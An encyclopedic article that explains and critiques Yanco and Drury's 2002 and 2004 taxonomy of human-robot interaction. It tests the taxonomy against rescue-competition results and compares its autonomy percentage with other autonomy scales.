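# Yanco and Drury's taxonomy of human-robot interaction

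## The original taxonomy of 2002

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study and design of systems in which people and robots work together or affect each other. The field covers machines as different as a tracked robot that a firefighter steers through rubble, a wheelchair that avoids walls by itself, a wheeled museum guide, and a robotic toy dog. A taxonomy is a set of categories, each with permitted values, that lets researchers describe and compare such systems in the same terms.

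Holly Yanco, a roboticist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, had finished a doctoral thesis at MIT in 2000 on a robotic wheelchair that shares control with its user. Jill Drury, of the research organisation MITRE, had studied software for groups, the subject of her 2001 thesis at Lowell.

Yanco and Drury's *A Taxonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (2002) begins with the variety of robots in the field. Robots that search collapsed buildings or clean up hazardous material are meant to keep the operator away from the site. Robots that help elderly or disabled people share a room with their users and often carry them. Sony's robot dog Aibo provides company. Yanco and Drury presented the paper at a similarly varied symposium. The contents list from AAAI (2002), the artificial intelligence society that ran the event, includes a "little red robot" with a personality and an assistant for spacewalking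 astronauts. Without common terms, it was hard to tell whether a lesson from a rescue robot applied to a robotic wheelchair.

The division of labour between person and machine varied just as much. Under teleoperation a person controls the robot directly, usually from a distance. The operator of NASA's Robonaut, on the ground or aboard a spacecraft, wore gloves that moved the robot's hands and glasses that showed the robot's view. Under shared control the robot does part of the task and the person does the rest. Yanco's wheelchair, Wheelesley, kept to the centre of a path and avoided obstacles, while the user chose the direction. Minerva, which gave tours of a Smithsonian museum, was among the most autonomous robots and found its own way with a map.

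### What the authors took from earlier schemes

Yanco and Drury started from human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that designs and evaluates computer systems for human use, rather than from robotics. They held that HRI is a branch of HCI because a robot is a computing-intensive system that people build for their own benefit. They also placed HRI within computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how computers help groups work together. Several people running several robots clearly fit that description, but to include one person with one robot, they also had to assume that the robot counts as a partner, though an unequal one.

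This argument shows that research on computers and group work can inform HRI, which is enough for the taxonomy, but it doesn't rule out problems specific to HRI. In 2002, Jean Scholtz of the US standards institute NIST listed four differences between HRI and HCI. The taxonomy has no category for two of them, that mobile robots must deal with physical surroundings and that they tend to develop hardware faults. *Applying CSCW and HCI Techniques to Human-Robot Interaction*, a later paper by Drury, Scholtz and Yanco, acknowledged that people bring free will and a minimum of cognitive ability to a collaboration while robots do not, and that concepts from group work need adjusting before they fit HRI.

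The closest existing scheme was Arvin Agah's, from 2001, which sorted human interactions with intelligent systems by application, research approach, system autonomy, interaction distance and interaction media. Yanco and Drury kept autonomy and distance. They divided autonomy more finely than Agah, who had only "without" and "with some", and merged his separate distance values for different buildings, different cities, space and the sea floor into a single "different place". They dropped research approach because it describes a paper, and they wanted to classify working systems. They dropped interaction media because Agah listed input and output devices, and they thought the information an interface gives its operator mattered more. They also dropped application, which caused trouble later.

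Yanco and Drury took the taxonomy's time and space categories from research on groupware, which is software that supports a group at a common task. Ellis, Gibbs and Rein (1991) had sorted groupware in a grid, by whether people use it at the same time or at different times, and in the same place or in different places. A meeting room with shared screens is same time, same place, while a document editor that several people use at once from their own offices is same time, different place. A physical bulletin board is different time, same place, and email is different in both. Yanco and Drury kept the whole grid and applied it to people and robots instead of only people. Ellis and colleagues had remarked that other dimensions, such as group size, could be added, and the taxonomy's ratio of people to robots is a similar addition.

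Nickerson's *A Taxonomy of Collaborative Applications* (1997) had extended a similar grid by adding the mode of communication, which could be sound, sight, documents or any combination of them. With two options for time, two for place and seven for mode, the scheme has 28 classes. Nickerson admitted that some are useless, since people in the same room at the same time gain little from seeing each other without hearing. Yanco and Drury objected that the scheme omits touch, which people and robots also use to communicate. They agreed that the mode of communication matters, and set out to cover both how a person controls a robot and the sensor data that comes back. However, they created a category only for the sensor data, so the taxonomy does not distinguish between operators who wear gloves, hold a joystick or speak.

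*A Taxonomy for Multi-Agent Robotics*, by Dudek, Jenkin and colleagues, describes a group of robots along seven axes: its size, the range, topology and bandwidth of its communication, how fast it can rearrange itself, the computing power of each member, and whether the members are alike. Size and likeness have clear counterparts in the HRI taxonomy, which has a single distinction between robots that coordinate and robots that do not in place of the three communication axes. Dudek and colleagues also sorted tasks by whether they need several robots. Their example of a task that does is a missile launch that requires turning two distant keys at the same moment.

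Tucker Balch's 2002 scheme described the task in more detail, with entries for time limits, measures of performance, competition for resources and what each robot can observe. The later survey *Multi-Agent Foraging* groups these under the axes of task environment, robotic platform and performance. Yanco and Drury described Balch's scheme but adopted none of its task entries, which is at least consistent with their leaving out the application.

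### Who controls which robot

Redfield (2021) explains in *A review of robotics taxonomies in terms of form and structure* that the classifier in a traditional taxonomy follows one path down a hierarchy. The HRI taxonomy instead gives a system a value in each of seven categories, so two systems can agree in five and differ in two.

In the category of autonomy and intervention, AUTONOMY is the percentage of time the robot carries out its task alone, and INTERVENTION is the percentage of time a person must control it. The two sum to 100%. Robonaut has AUTONOMY=0% and INTERVENTION=100%. Minerva and Polly, a robot that gave tours of one floor of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, are near 100% and 0%, and Yanco and Drury put Wheelesley at 75% and 25%. For some robots, these values change during operation because an operator may want to override the robot, or the robot may have to take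 over when communications fail. Researchers call this adjustable autonomy, and the taxonomy gives such robots a range for each value. A rescue robot that can drive itself for up to half of a mission, but whose operator can also choose to steer throughout, would have AUTONOMY=0–50% and INTERVENTION=50–100%.

HUMAN-ROBOT-RATIO is the number of people over the number of robots, written as an unreduced fraction. Two people with four robots make 2/4. Reducing this to 1/2, the value for one person with two robots, would hide the fact that two people can issue conflicting orders. Where either number varies, a range takes its place in the fraction. The 2002 paper has no worked example, but one can be drawn from the rescue competitions that Drury and colleagues analysed, where a single operator ran one or more robots. The fraction there has 1 on top and a range underneath.

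Even an unreduced ratio does not show who communicates with whom. The category of shared interaction, INTERACTION, therefore depends on whether several people agree on their commands before issuing them or send them independently, and whether several robots divide the work among themselves or each act on their own orders. Yanco and Drury use "team" for members who coordinate and "multiple" for members who act independently. Each side of the system can be one, a team or multiple, which makes nine patterns. The grid shows them with examples adapted from the paper.

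| | One robot | Robot team | Multiple robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One human** | A person drives a robotic wheelchair | A person orders a room cleaned; one robot vacuums, another washes the windows | A soldier gives each robot a different target |
| **Human team** | A firefighter and a medic agree where a robot should look for a victim | Rescuers agree on one command and the robots split the work | Soldiers agree which robot gets which target |
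| **Multiple humans** | Two people place separate orders with one delivery robot | People who have not conferred give orders to a group of cleaning robots | Excluded |

In practice, the rows differ in who resolves conflicts. A human team does so before sending any command. With multiple humans, the robots have to do it. A delivery robot that receives one order for a sandwich and another for a steak needs some rule, perhaps first come, first served. Yanco and Drury matched each of the eight permitted patterns with a case from ordinary computing, which lends some support to their view of HRI as group work. One person with multiple robots resembles someone holding several instant-message conversations at once. Other matches are looser. They compared a human team with a robot team to two groups of lawyers negotiating a settlement by video, but neither group of lawyers takes orders from the other.

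Yanco and Drury excluded the ninth pattern, "multiple humans, multiple robots", because they believed that "some coordination must happen at either the human or robot end". But such coordination does not seem necessary. Two people could each drive a robot in the same building, one inspecting pipes for the landlord and the other measuring rooms for an insurer, and both could do their jobs even if the drivers had never spoken and the robots exchanged no messages.

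A defender could fairly describe these as two separate systems, each with one human and one robot, as long as the robots sharing the floor stay apart. But if the robots meet in a doorway too narrow for both, what one driver can do depends on the other. Describing the pairs separately leaves out that dependence, which a safety engineer would want to know about.

The other possible defence of the exclusion is that coordination does begin at the doorway, since one driver sees the other robot on camera and backs away. Yanco and Drury did not define coordination, so it is unclear whether this counts. Their human teams agree on commands beforehand, which these drivers have not done. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a survey, defines coordination as information sharing and separates it from cooperation, which requires shared intent. Under that definition, the drivers coordinate only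 if watching someone counts as sharing information with them. Dudek and colleagues do allow that robots can communicate indirectly, by observing one another's presence or behaviour. Such a loose reading would justify the exclusion, but it would also make any two "multiple" robots a "team" as soon as one swerved around the other, which would erase the distinction that generates the patterns.

Research on groups of robots and groups of operators supports the same conclusion. Dudek and colleagues describe swarms that solve simple, highly parallel tasks without communication. Performance suffers because no one can direct a robot to unfinished work that it cannot sense, and whether the swarm completes the task can depend on chance. *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 18 participants and nine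 robots moved objects collectively. Participants could talk or show their actions and intentions through the interface, and combining the two worked best. This is good evidence that coordination helps people who share a task, but the pipe inspector and the insurer's surveyor do not share one.

Redfield's diagram of the taxonomy lists all nine patterns, including the one Yanco and Drury excluded. Their 2004 paper, *Classifying Human-Robot Interaction*, still lists eight and repeats their original reason for the exclusion.

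### What the operator sees and what is at stake

Decision support covers the sensor information an interface gives the operator and how far software has combined or processed it first. The taxonomy describes this with four lists. AVAILABLE-SENSORS lists every type of sensor on the robot. PROVIDED-SENSORS lists the subset whose data reach the operator, since a robot may navigate by sonar but show its operator only video. SENSOR-FUSION lists which sensors the software combines and what it produces from them. For example, if it combines sonar and ladar (ranging by laser) into a map on the screen, the entry is {{sonar, ladar} → map}. PRE-PROCESSING lists how the software processes data before display, such as {sonar → map}, or {video → highlight red regions} if it highlights the red areas of a video image.

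Using the list of available sensors as a baseline, a reader can see what the interface designer could have shown but chose not to. The definitions are less clear about data that reach the operator only in altered form. For example, if the screen shows a map made from sonar but no sonar readings, one person classifying the system might list sonar under PROVIDED-SENSORS and another might leave it out.

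Yanco and Drury wanted this category to help explain performance. They expected an operator to find a robot easier to control with a map than with raw readings from every sonar sensor, but they did not test this in 2002. Consistent with this expectation, Drury and colleagues later reported that operators at rescue competitions navigated the arena more successfully when their systems had maps. The teams also differed in their robots and operators, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the map.

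CRITICALITY is how much a failed task could harm a person, rated high, medium or low. Urban search and rescue is high, because a mistake could hurt a trapped survivor. Robot soccer is low, because a team that fails only loses the game. Hospital delivery is medium, because a laboratory sample that arrives late could do harm. Yanco and Drury called the measure highly subjective, and tried to make it more precise by defining a critical task as one where failure affects a human life. The rating depends on the task, so it can change for the same robot. If the hospital robot carries lunch instead of a sample, they consider its work much less critical.

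The time and space category applies the groupware grid as two values, TIME (synchronous or asynchronous) and SPACE (collocated or non-collocated). A robotic wheelchair is synchronous and collocated with its user, and a rescue robot is synchronous and non-collocated. The Mars rover is asynchronous and non-collocated, since it works largely alone and far from its controllers. The example of an asynchronous and collocated robot is a factory robot that occupies the same spot as a human worker who does the same job later.

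Yanco and Drury argued that Agah's distances could be merged because distance matters for the time lag it causes, and this category handles the lag, but it does so only at the extremes. An operator in the next room and one steering a robot in orbit, with a delay of a second or two on each command, would both count as synchronous and non-collocated, though the second has a much harder job.

ROBOT-TEAM-COMPOSITION applies to systems with more than one robot. A team is homogeneous if all its robots are of one type and heterogeneous if they are of several. The value for a heterogeneous team can also list the types and the number of each, such as two tracked robots and one flying robot. The category is again included because of the interface, since one display design can serve a set of identical robots, whereas data from different kinds of robot are harder to present coherently. "Team" has a wider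 sense here than in the shared-interaction patterns because it includes robots that never coordinate. Dudek and colleagues make a finer distinction in their corresponding category, separating robots with the same hardware and software from robots that only have the same body. Two robots that look alike but run different programs would presumably count as homogeneous in the HRI taxonomy, though they might behave in ways their operator doesn't expect.

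Yanco and Drury believed that these seven categories formed "a complete taxonomy". Nickerson had been more careful, writing that the comprehensiveness of the 28 classes needed further research. The missing ninth pattern is one reason to doubt that the taxonomy is complete, but the omission of application is a bigger one. Yanco and Drury left application out because they thought interaction distance and team composition reflected it, and they added criticality as a partial substitute.

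The 2002 taxonomy chose to leave out task type, so it can classify robots with different jobs identically. For example, a rescue robot and a bomb-disposal robot that are each driven remotely by one operator using video both have AUTONOMY=0%, a ratio of 1/1 and high criticality. Their remaining values can match as well, even though one operator is searching a large, unknown space for people and the other is handling a single dangerous object whose position is known. The omission matters more because Drury and colleagues hoped to use the taxonomy to predict roughly how efficient a system would be and how much mental effort it would demand, both of which surely depend on the job. In 2004 Yanco and Drury added task type, along with categories for the robot's form, the person's role and the physical distance between person and robot.

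## The 2004 update and a test on four rescue-robot teams

Yanco and Drury wrote their 2004 update, *Classifying Human-Robot Interaction*, partly because research on social robots had grown. They kept the seven original categories and added four. Two of these, the person's role and the physical distance between person and robot, describe the social side of the work. The other two are the type of task and the robot's form.

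### The four additions

TASK gives the robot's job in a few words, such as urban search and rescue, delivery, toy, or walking aid for the blind. Yanco and Drury had chosen to leave the application out in 2002, but they now held that the task affects a system's design and use so much that a classification must include it. The category distinguishes a rescue robot from a bomb-disposal robot when their other values match.

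Yanco and Drury also expected the TASK category to convey the robot's surroundings, which have no category of their own. This is probably good enough for a toy, but urban search and rescue could take place in an office with overturned chairs or inside a collapsed building, and a robot that copes with the first may be useless in the second. TASK also has no fixed list of values. One person might write "delivery" where another writes "hospital delivery", and a reader looking for comparable systems would have to notice that the two overlap.

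ROBOT-MORPHOLOGY has three values: anthropomorphic for robots that look like people, zoomorphic for robots that look like animals, and functional for robots whose shape follows from their job. Yanco and Drury included it because a robot's appearance affects how people expect it to behave. They took the values from a 2002 survey of social robots by Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, which had a fourth, "caricatured", for robots with simplified or stereotyped features. Yanco and Drury dropped it and classed each caricatured robot as anthropomorphic or zoomorphic, whichever fit better. A delivery cart with two cartoon eyes is hard to classify this way, because it doesn't look much like a person or an animal, but "functional" would leave out the eyes, the one feature its designers meant people to react to.

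INTERACTION-ROLE takes one or more of five values from a 2003 paper by Jean Scholtz. A supervisor monitors a robot and may tell it where to go, but lets it drive itself. An operator steps in to steer it or change its behaviour. A teammate works alongside it, as when a person and a factory robot assemble different parts of one product. A mechanic or programmer changes its hardware or software. A bystander doesn't control it but has to understand enough of what it is doing to share a space with it, like someone who walks into a room where a robot is vacuuming.

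Scholtz's earlier scheme, which Yanco and Drury described in 2002, had only three levels: supervisor, peer and mechanic. "Mechanic" then meant someone teleoperating a robot, but its meaning changed when Scholtz separated the operator from the person who does repairs. The bystander role was new, and it makes the human-robot ratio ambiguous, because Yanco and Drury define the numerator as the number of humans but elsewhere in the same passage refer to operators. If bystanders count, the ratio for a museum guide robot changes whenever a visitor walks past.

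PHYSICAL_PROXIMITY uses five modes that Huttenrauch and Eklundh had proposed for people and robots in the same place: avoiding, passing, following, approaching and touching. Yanco and Drury added "none" for people and robots in different places. The values run from less to more physical contact, and a system gets the closest one that applies, so a robotic wheelchair is "touching". For remote robots, the category only repeats what SPACE records. It is also unclear whose distance counts when people are at different distances from the robot. A rescue robot works away from its operator, which suggests "none", but it may have to touch a survivor.

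### HRI awareness

The 2004 paper also connected the taxonomy to HRI awareness, which is what the people and robots in a system know about each other's location, activities, status and commands. In 2001, Drury had defined awareness for groupware as a participant's understanding of who else is present and what they are doing. Human-robot interaction needed a different definition because a person has to understand the robot's situation, while the robot mainly has to know what the person wants.

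Drury and colleagues divide HRI awareness into five components:

- Human-robot awareness is people's knowledge of the robots' locations, identities, activities, status and surroundings, and of how certain that knowledge is.
- Robot-human awareness is the robots' knowledge of people's commands, and of any limits that may require them to disobey. A robot that stops short of a wall while its driver pushes the joystick forward is applying such a limit.
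- Human-human awareness is people's knowledge of one another's locations, identities and activities.
- Robot-robot awareness is the robots' knowledge of one another's plans and of any commands they give each other.
- Overall mission awareness is people's understanding of the shared goal and of the progress towards it.

If a system fails to provide information of one of these kinds that it should have provided, they call this an awareness violation.

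Yanco and Drury then worked out which components of awareness each interaction pattern requires. All eight patterns require human-robot and robot-human awareness, and overall mission awareness always helps. The three patterns with a human team also require human-human awareness. For example, a pilot and a sensor operator flying one drone must each know what the other is doing. The three patterns with a robot team also require robot-robot awareness, so that two robots searching a building do not both search the same room. The pattern with both a human team and a robot team requires all of these. Designers can therefore use the distinction between "team" and "multiple" to work out what information a system has to carry.

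However, awareness did not become a twelfth category. The pattern shows which kinds of awareness a system needs but not whether its interface supplies them. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, similarly define the human side as the operator's conscious knowledge of the team's states, actions, plans and environment, although Drury and colleagues had listed plans only under robots' knowledge of each other.

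### Four teams at the 2002 rescue competition

In *Beyond Usability Evaluation*, Yanco, Drury and Scholtz (2004) analysed the four teams, out of eight, that reached the final rounds of the 2002 AAAI Robot Rescue Competition. In each 15-minute run, an operator at a remote station searched for mannequins in an arena that NIST had designed to resemble a damaged building. Some mannequins gave off heat, moved their fingers or played recorded calls for help. The judges imposed minor penalties for bumps and major ones for serious damage, such as bringing down part of a collapsed floor.

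The researchers filmed the robots, the screens and the operators. They used the video of runs 1 and 3 to code what each operator was doing at every second, such as navigating, examining a victim or dealing with a failure. Agreement between coders, measured by kappa, was 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The operators had built the systems, so their results probably show the best that each interface allowed. A visiting fire chief also tried two of the systems, but one person's attempts are not enough to show how rescue workers in general would manage.

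*Rescuing Interfaces*, Yanco and Drury's later study of the competitions from 2002 to 2004, describes the four teams' systems. Team A had a wheeled robot and four Aibo robot dogs, which rode on a rack at its back until the operator undocked them. Team B had one wheeled robot with four modes, from plain teleoperation to driving itself. Team C had two identical round robots, which the operator could steer directly or send to a chosen point while they avoided obstacles. Team D built two robots with the same sensors, one on wheels and one on tracks, and teleoperated both.

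None of the researchers published taxonomy values for these teams, so the values in the table come from applying the 2004 definitions to the researchers' descriptions.

| Category | Team A | Team B | Team C | Team D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type | Urban search and rescue | Urban search and rescue | Urban search and rescue | Urban search and rescue |
| Criticality | High | High | High | High |
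| Robot morphology | Functional and zoomorphic | Functional | Functional | Functional |
| Human-robot ratio | 1/5 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Robot team composition | Heterogeneous: one wheeled robot, four dogs | Does not apply | Homogeneous | Heterogeneous: one wheeled, one tracked |
| Shared interaction | One human, multiple robots | One human, one robot | One human, multiple robots | One human, multiple robots |
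| Interaction role | Operator | Operator, supervisor | Operator, supervisor | Operator |
| Physical proximity | None | None | None | None |
| Decision support | Video, laser readings; laser and odometry → map | Video, thermal image; sensors → blocked directions | Video; waypoints → map | Video only |
| Time and space | Synchronous, non-collocated | Synchronous, non-collocated | Synchronous, non-collocated | Synchronous, non-collocated |
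| AUTONOMY | 0% | 0% to near 100% | From 0% to an unknown upper value | 0% |

INTERVENTION is the remainder in each case. Several of the other entries are debatable. Team A's robots have two forms, but Yanco and Drury allow more than one value only for roles, so a strict reader would have to choose between "functional" and "zoomorphic". Real search and rescue has high criticality, but a competition with mannequins is arguably closer to robot soccer, which they rate low.

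Team A has a ratio of 1/5, but its operator drove one robot at a time, so the working ratio at any moment was 1/1. Team D's operator also drove its two robots one at a time. The 2002 rules gave extra points when different robots found different victims. The organisers had hoped this would encourage robots to search simultaneously, but teams collected the bonus by driving their robots in turn. Only Team C came close to simultaneous searching. Its operator could send one robot to a goal and command the other while the first was still moving, but its ratio is the same as Team D's.

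Whether Team D's robots were heterogeneous depends on what makes two robots different types. They had different bodies, one type wheeled and the other tracked, which would make them heterogeneous. But Yanco and Drury introduced the category because different robots are harder to present in one interface, and Team D's robots had the same sensors and controls, so for that purpose they were homogeneous. Team D's map is also hard to classify. The team had entered a map of the arena in advance, and the operator marked victims on it. Although the map was on the operator's screen throughout, it is not listed under decision support because no sensor produced it.

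### Whether the categories track performance

In the competition study, each run's score was the number of victims found minus penalties, multiplied by a factor for accuracy. Team A came first, and Scholtz, Yanco and Drury attributed much of the difference between teams to maps. But the accuracy factor was higher for maps that a system had made, so a team with such a map would score higher even if the map had not helped its operator find anyone. The next table shows the results with and without that factor.

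| | Study's score, runs 1 and 3 | Same runs, no accuracy factor | Average of all three runs, no accuracy factor | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | Third |
| Team B | Lowest | −0.75 | −1.8 | Technical award |
| Team C | 3.15 | 6.25 | 1.8 | Second |
| Team D | 3.075 | 5.75 | 2.8 | First |

Team A kept all its points under the accuracy factor, while Teams C and D lost about half of theirs. Without that factor, Team A falls to third. The averages in the fourth column are from Yanco and Drury, who dropped the accuracy factor in the later study and added run 2, in which Team D found seven victims. (The penalties listed there would give Team B −1.5 for runs 1 and 3 instead of −0.75, but it is last either way.) The official result is also an imperfect measure, because it included the bonus for using several robots. The judges also penalised Team D for looking at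 the arena before its first run, in which it covered almost four times as much ground as in its third. The evidence that maps helped is weak, because there were only four teams and their ranking changes with the formula.

Four of the taxonomy's categories (task type, criticality, physical proximity, and time and space) have the same value for every team, so they cannot explain any difference in scores. Among the categories that vary, autonomy gives the most surprising result, because Team B offered its operator the most modes and came last. One reason was unrelated to autonomy. The operator drove for several minutes with the camera pointing off to one side, and nothing on the screen indicated this.

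Team B returned in 2003 with the same model of robot and won. Its average, without the accuracy factor, rose from −1.8 to 2.2. By then its mapping software worked, the video was on the main screen instead of a separate monitor, and indicators showed where the camera was pointing. Of these changes, only the map would clearly show up in the taxonomy, so someone comparing the two classifications might credit the map with the whole improvement. The arena and the placement of victims had also changed.

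Team C's results are also evidence against the idea that more autonomy means better performance. The team used the same model of robot for three years and moved from more autonomous operation towards teleoperation, while its average rose from 1.8 to 2.2 and then to 3.0. In that time it also replaced an interface made up mostly of 14 text windows with a single full-screen window and a joystick. Most of its gain came from fewer penalties, not from finding more victims. A clearer display could plausibly explain that, though the team was also gaining experience.

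### Later evidence

Drury and colleagues had hoped that a system's values in the taxonomy would give a rough idea of its efficiency and of the mental effort it demands. The 2002 competition was not an adequate test of this, since four teams are too few to separate the effects of eleven categories. The researchers also did not measure mental effort, because they could not interrupt operators during a run. The group's later studies did not use the taxonomy's values to predict results, so they provide only indirect evidence.

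The closest thing to a test is the three-year study, which covers 13 entries by teams that reached the finals. To explain the teams' results, Yanco and Drury used interface features that the taxonomy does not record: how much of the screen showed video, maps and other sensor data, whether windows overlapped, and how many displays the operator had to watch. They found no strong correlation between the size of the video window and a team's performance in a given year. The number of displays seemed to matter more. Every team that finished first or second used one display, except Team D in 2002, whose operator used the second display mainly to mark victims. This could be a coincidence, since the entries also differed in their robots and operators.

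HRI awareness received more attention. In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004) examined 12 runs by the top three teams at another competition, RoboCup 2003. They looked for critical incidents, in which a robot could have damaged itself, a victim or its surroundings. They found 52 with bad outcomes and attributed all of them to a lack of human-robot awareness. However, the other components of awareness had little chance to fail, because each team had one operator, the robots did not exchange information or act autonomously, and the mission was simple. Deciding what counted as an incident was also harder than classifying it, and only 71% of the incidents were identified by both coders.

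Poor awareness does not explain every collision by a remote driver, although the driver would usually have avoided the obstacle if its position had been clear. In *Rescuing Interfaces*, Yanco and Drury report that operators with good awareness still occasionally damaged the arena or their robots.

In *LASSOing HRI*, Drury, Keyes and Yanco made a more controlled comparison. Eight people with search-and-rescue experience each drove two similar wheeled robots, one with an interface built around a three-dimensional map and the other with an interface built around video. They thought aloud as they looked for victims. The researchers judged whether each of the participants' 192 remarks showed good or poor awareness of the robot's location, activities, surroundings and status, and of the overall mission.

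Drury and colleagues conclude that the map interface was better for awareness of location and status, and the video interface for awareness of surroundings and activities. Only the result for activities was statistically significant (p = 0.02). With the video interface, 15.2% of remarks showed a correct understanding of what the robot was doing, against 6% with the map. When the picture stopped moving, people could see at once that the robot was stuck. The finding on status is much weaker, since the map interface drew only two positive remarks and the video interface one. For location, the map interface drew slightly more positive remarks but also more negative ones. The robot with the video interface also had lights and a rear camera, which may explain part of its advantage in awareness of surroundings.

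Both interfaces showed video and a map, so each system's decision-support entries would list both. The entries would not show which of the two dominated the screen, which was the main design difference the experiment was meant to study.

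## The autonomy percentage and other scales of autonomy

AUTONOMY and INTERVENTION are both shares of time, so in principle an observer could measure them with a stopwatch. Yanco and Drury's rule that the two sum to 100% works if either the robot or the person, but never both, is in charge at every moment. Their example of shared control, the robotic wheelchair Wheelesley, does not meet that condition.

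### Where the time goes

Yanco and Drury rated the Wheelesley wheelchair at AUTONOMY=75% and INTERVENTION=25%. On a trip down a corridor, the chair avoids obstacles while the user chooses the direction, and both do so the whole way. The figures therefore seem to divide responsibilities rather than time, with the chair doing three quarters of the work. Yanco and Drury gave no calculation for the figures, and their definition includes no way to weigh avoiding a wall against choosing a turn.

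The figures are hard to read as shares of time. Yanco and Drury justified the rating by what the chair and the user were each responsible for, without mentioning how long either spent on it. Even if the user counted as in control only while entering a command, and this took 15 seconds of each minute, the chair would still be avoiding obstacles during those 15 seconds, so it would be working for the whole minute and not three quarters of it.

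The definition suits a robot that alternates between driving itself and being driven by an operator. Suppose a hospital delivery robot runs for 60 minutes, and an operator spends 6 of them giving it destinations and steering it when something blocks the corridor. The robot has AUTONOMY=90% and INTERVENTION=10%. These values are the same whether the operator spends the other 54 minutes watching the robot's camera or doing something else. That difference matters to a hospital working out how many operators to hire, because an operator who has to keep watching one robot has little time for a second.

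Part of the hour may also count as neither autonomy nor intervention. If the robot stops at a closed door and waits 10 minutes for the operator to notice, it is not carrying out its task and nobody is controlling it. In that case, the robot works alone for only 44 minutes, or 73% of the hour, while the operator still drives for 10%. The taxonomy has no category for the remaining 17%. Calculating AUTONOMY by subtracting INTERVENTION from 100% would count the wait as autonomous work.

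Small differences in wording can greatly change the autonomy percentage. Redfield's diagram of the taxonomy gives the autonomy level as the percentage of time without human support, and "support" covers more than "control." If watching the camera counts as support, the delivery robot with an attentive operator drops from 90% to 0%, although it does the same work.

In their 2004 paper, Yanco and Drury called their definition of autonomy "very simple" and referred readers to a fuller classification by Hui-Min Huang and colleagues. They also noted that autonomy can be measured by how much a person can neglect a system. These remarks were not in the 2002 paper. Both alternatives were recent, but engineers had been ranking levels of automation since the 1970s.

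### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of autonomy came from research on underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control these vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. They recommended adding modest computer aids to human-operated machines, because nobody at the time knew how to build a fully autonomous underwater robot that could be trusted with a one-off job.

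Their scale has ten levels, based on who chooses an action and how much control the person keeps. At level 1 the person makes every decision. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 it acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

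The delivery robot is at level 1 while the operator steers. While it drives itself, its level depends on what it tells the operator. It is at level 7 if it reports every change of route, and at level 8 if the operator has to ask. If it announces its plans early enough for the operator to object, it is at level 6, but watching alone does not change the level. The 90% figure leaves out this useful information. However, the scale has no way to combine the two parts of the hour. A weighted average of levels 7 and 1 would be 6.4, which is meaningless because the levels are only ranked and the steps between them are not equal.

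In 2000 Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people had taken the ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the single scale by function in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. A machine can take over four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. For example, a medical scanner that marks suspicious areas but leaves the diagnosis to a doctor would score high on the first two stages and low on the third.

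The delivery robot would score high at all four stages while it drives itself, though perhaps less so on choosing actions, because the operator picks the destination. While the operator steers, the robot scores low on analysis, choice and action, but its camera still gathers information. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They argued that this decision matters because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, the robot's operator was a driver before the robot could drive itself, but now mostly monitors it. The 54 minutes the operator spends watching do not count toward INTERVENTION.

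### Neglect and surroundings

Michael Goodrich, Jacob Crandall and colleagues developed a measure called neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot can go without an operator's attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. A teleoperated robot stops being useful almost at once, while one that can follow a map may keep working acceptably for an hour.

This measure is closely related to INTERVENTION. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Goodrich defined a robot's attention demand as

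attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

where interaction time is how long the operator needs to get the robot working properly again. If the delivery robot can run for 54 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of steering, its attention demand is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%, the same as its INTERVENTION. If it instead needs 1 minute of steering after every 9 minutes alone, the attention demand is again 10%. But its operator could leave the building in the first case and could barely finish a phone call in the second. The neglect time (54 minutes or 9) shows this difference and the percentage does not.

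The inverse of attention demand gives an upper limit on how many such robots one person could run, which is ten in this case. This limit is optimistic because it assumes that no two robots ever need help at once and that the operator loses no time switching between them.

Neglect tolerance also separates how long a robot can be left alone from how long the operator actually leaves it alone. A nervous hospital operator might watch a robot that would have been fine alone for an hour. The robot's neglect time is still an hour, so the hospital can conclude that the watching is a habit it could change. But someone has to decide what performance is acceptable, and a robot that can be ignored for an hour in one building may need attention after five minutes in another.

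ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), the framework that Huang and colleagues developed at the US standards institute NIST, addresses that last problem. It rates a system on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its surroundings, and its independence from people. The delivery robot has a fairly simple mission and a high degree of independence. Its rating for surroundings would be low in an empty basement corridor and higher in a crowded emergency department. If it drives itself for 90% of the time in both places, it has the same AUTONOMY in the HRI taxonomy, though this is much harder to achieve in the emergency department. The operator's watching would affect the ALFUS rating if the assessor measured independence by estimating the operator's workload, but not if the assessor counted interventions.

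To produce this detail, an assessor has to break the mission into tasks, rate the surroundings and justify each score, whereas the taxonomy requires only one figure. ALFUS would therefore suit an army comparing expensive vehicles better than a researcher who wants to describe a robot in one line of a paper.

### Service robots and ratings by stage

In 2014 Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers published a ten-level scale of autonomy for service robots, which do useful jobs for people in places such as homes and hospitals. The levels are based on who senses the surroundings, who plans and who acts. They run from manual operation, where the person does all three, to full autonomy, where the robot does.

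This scale is the only one here that describes the wheelchair well. One of its lower levels, assisted teleoperation, covers a robot that a person steers but that turns away by itself when it gets too close to an obstacle. Wheelesley fits this level closely, and using the scale doesn't require assigning a percentage to its obstacle avoidance.

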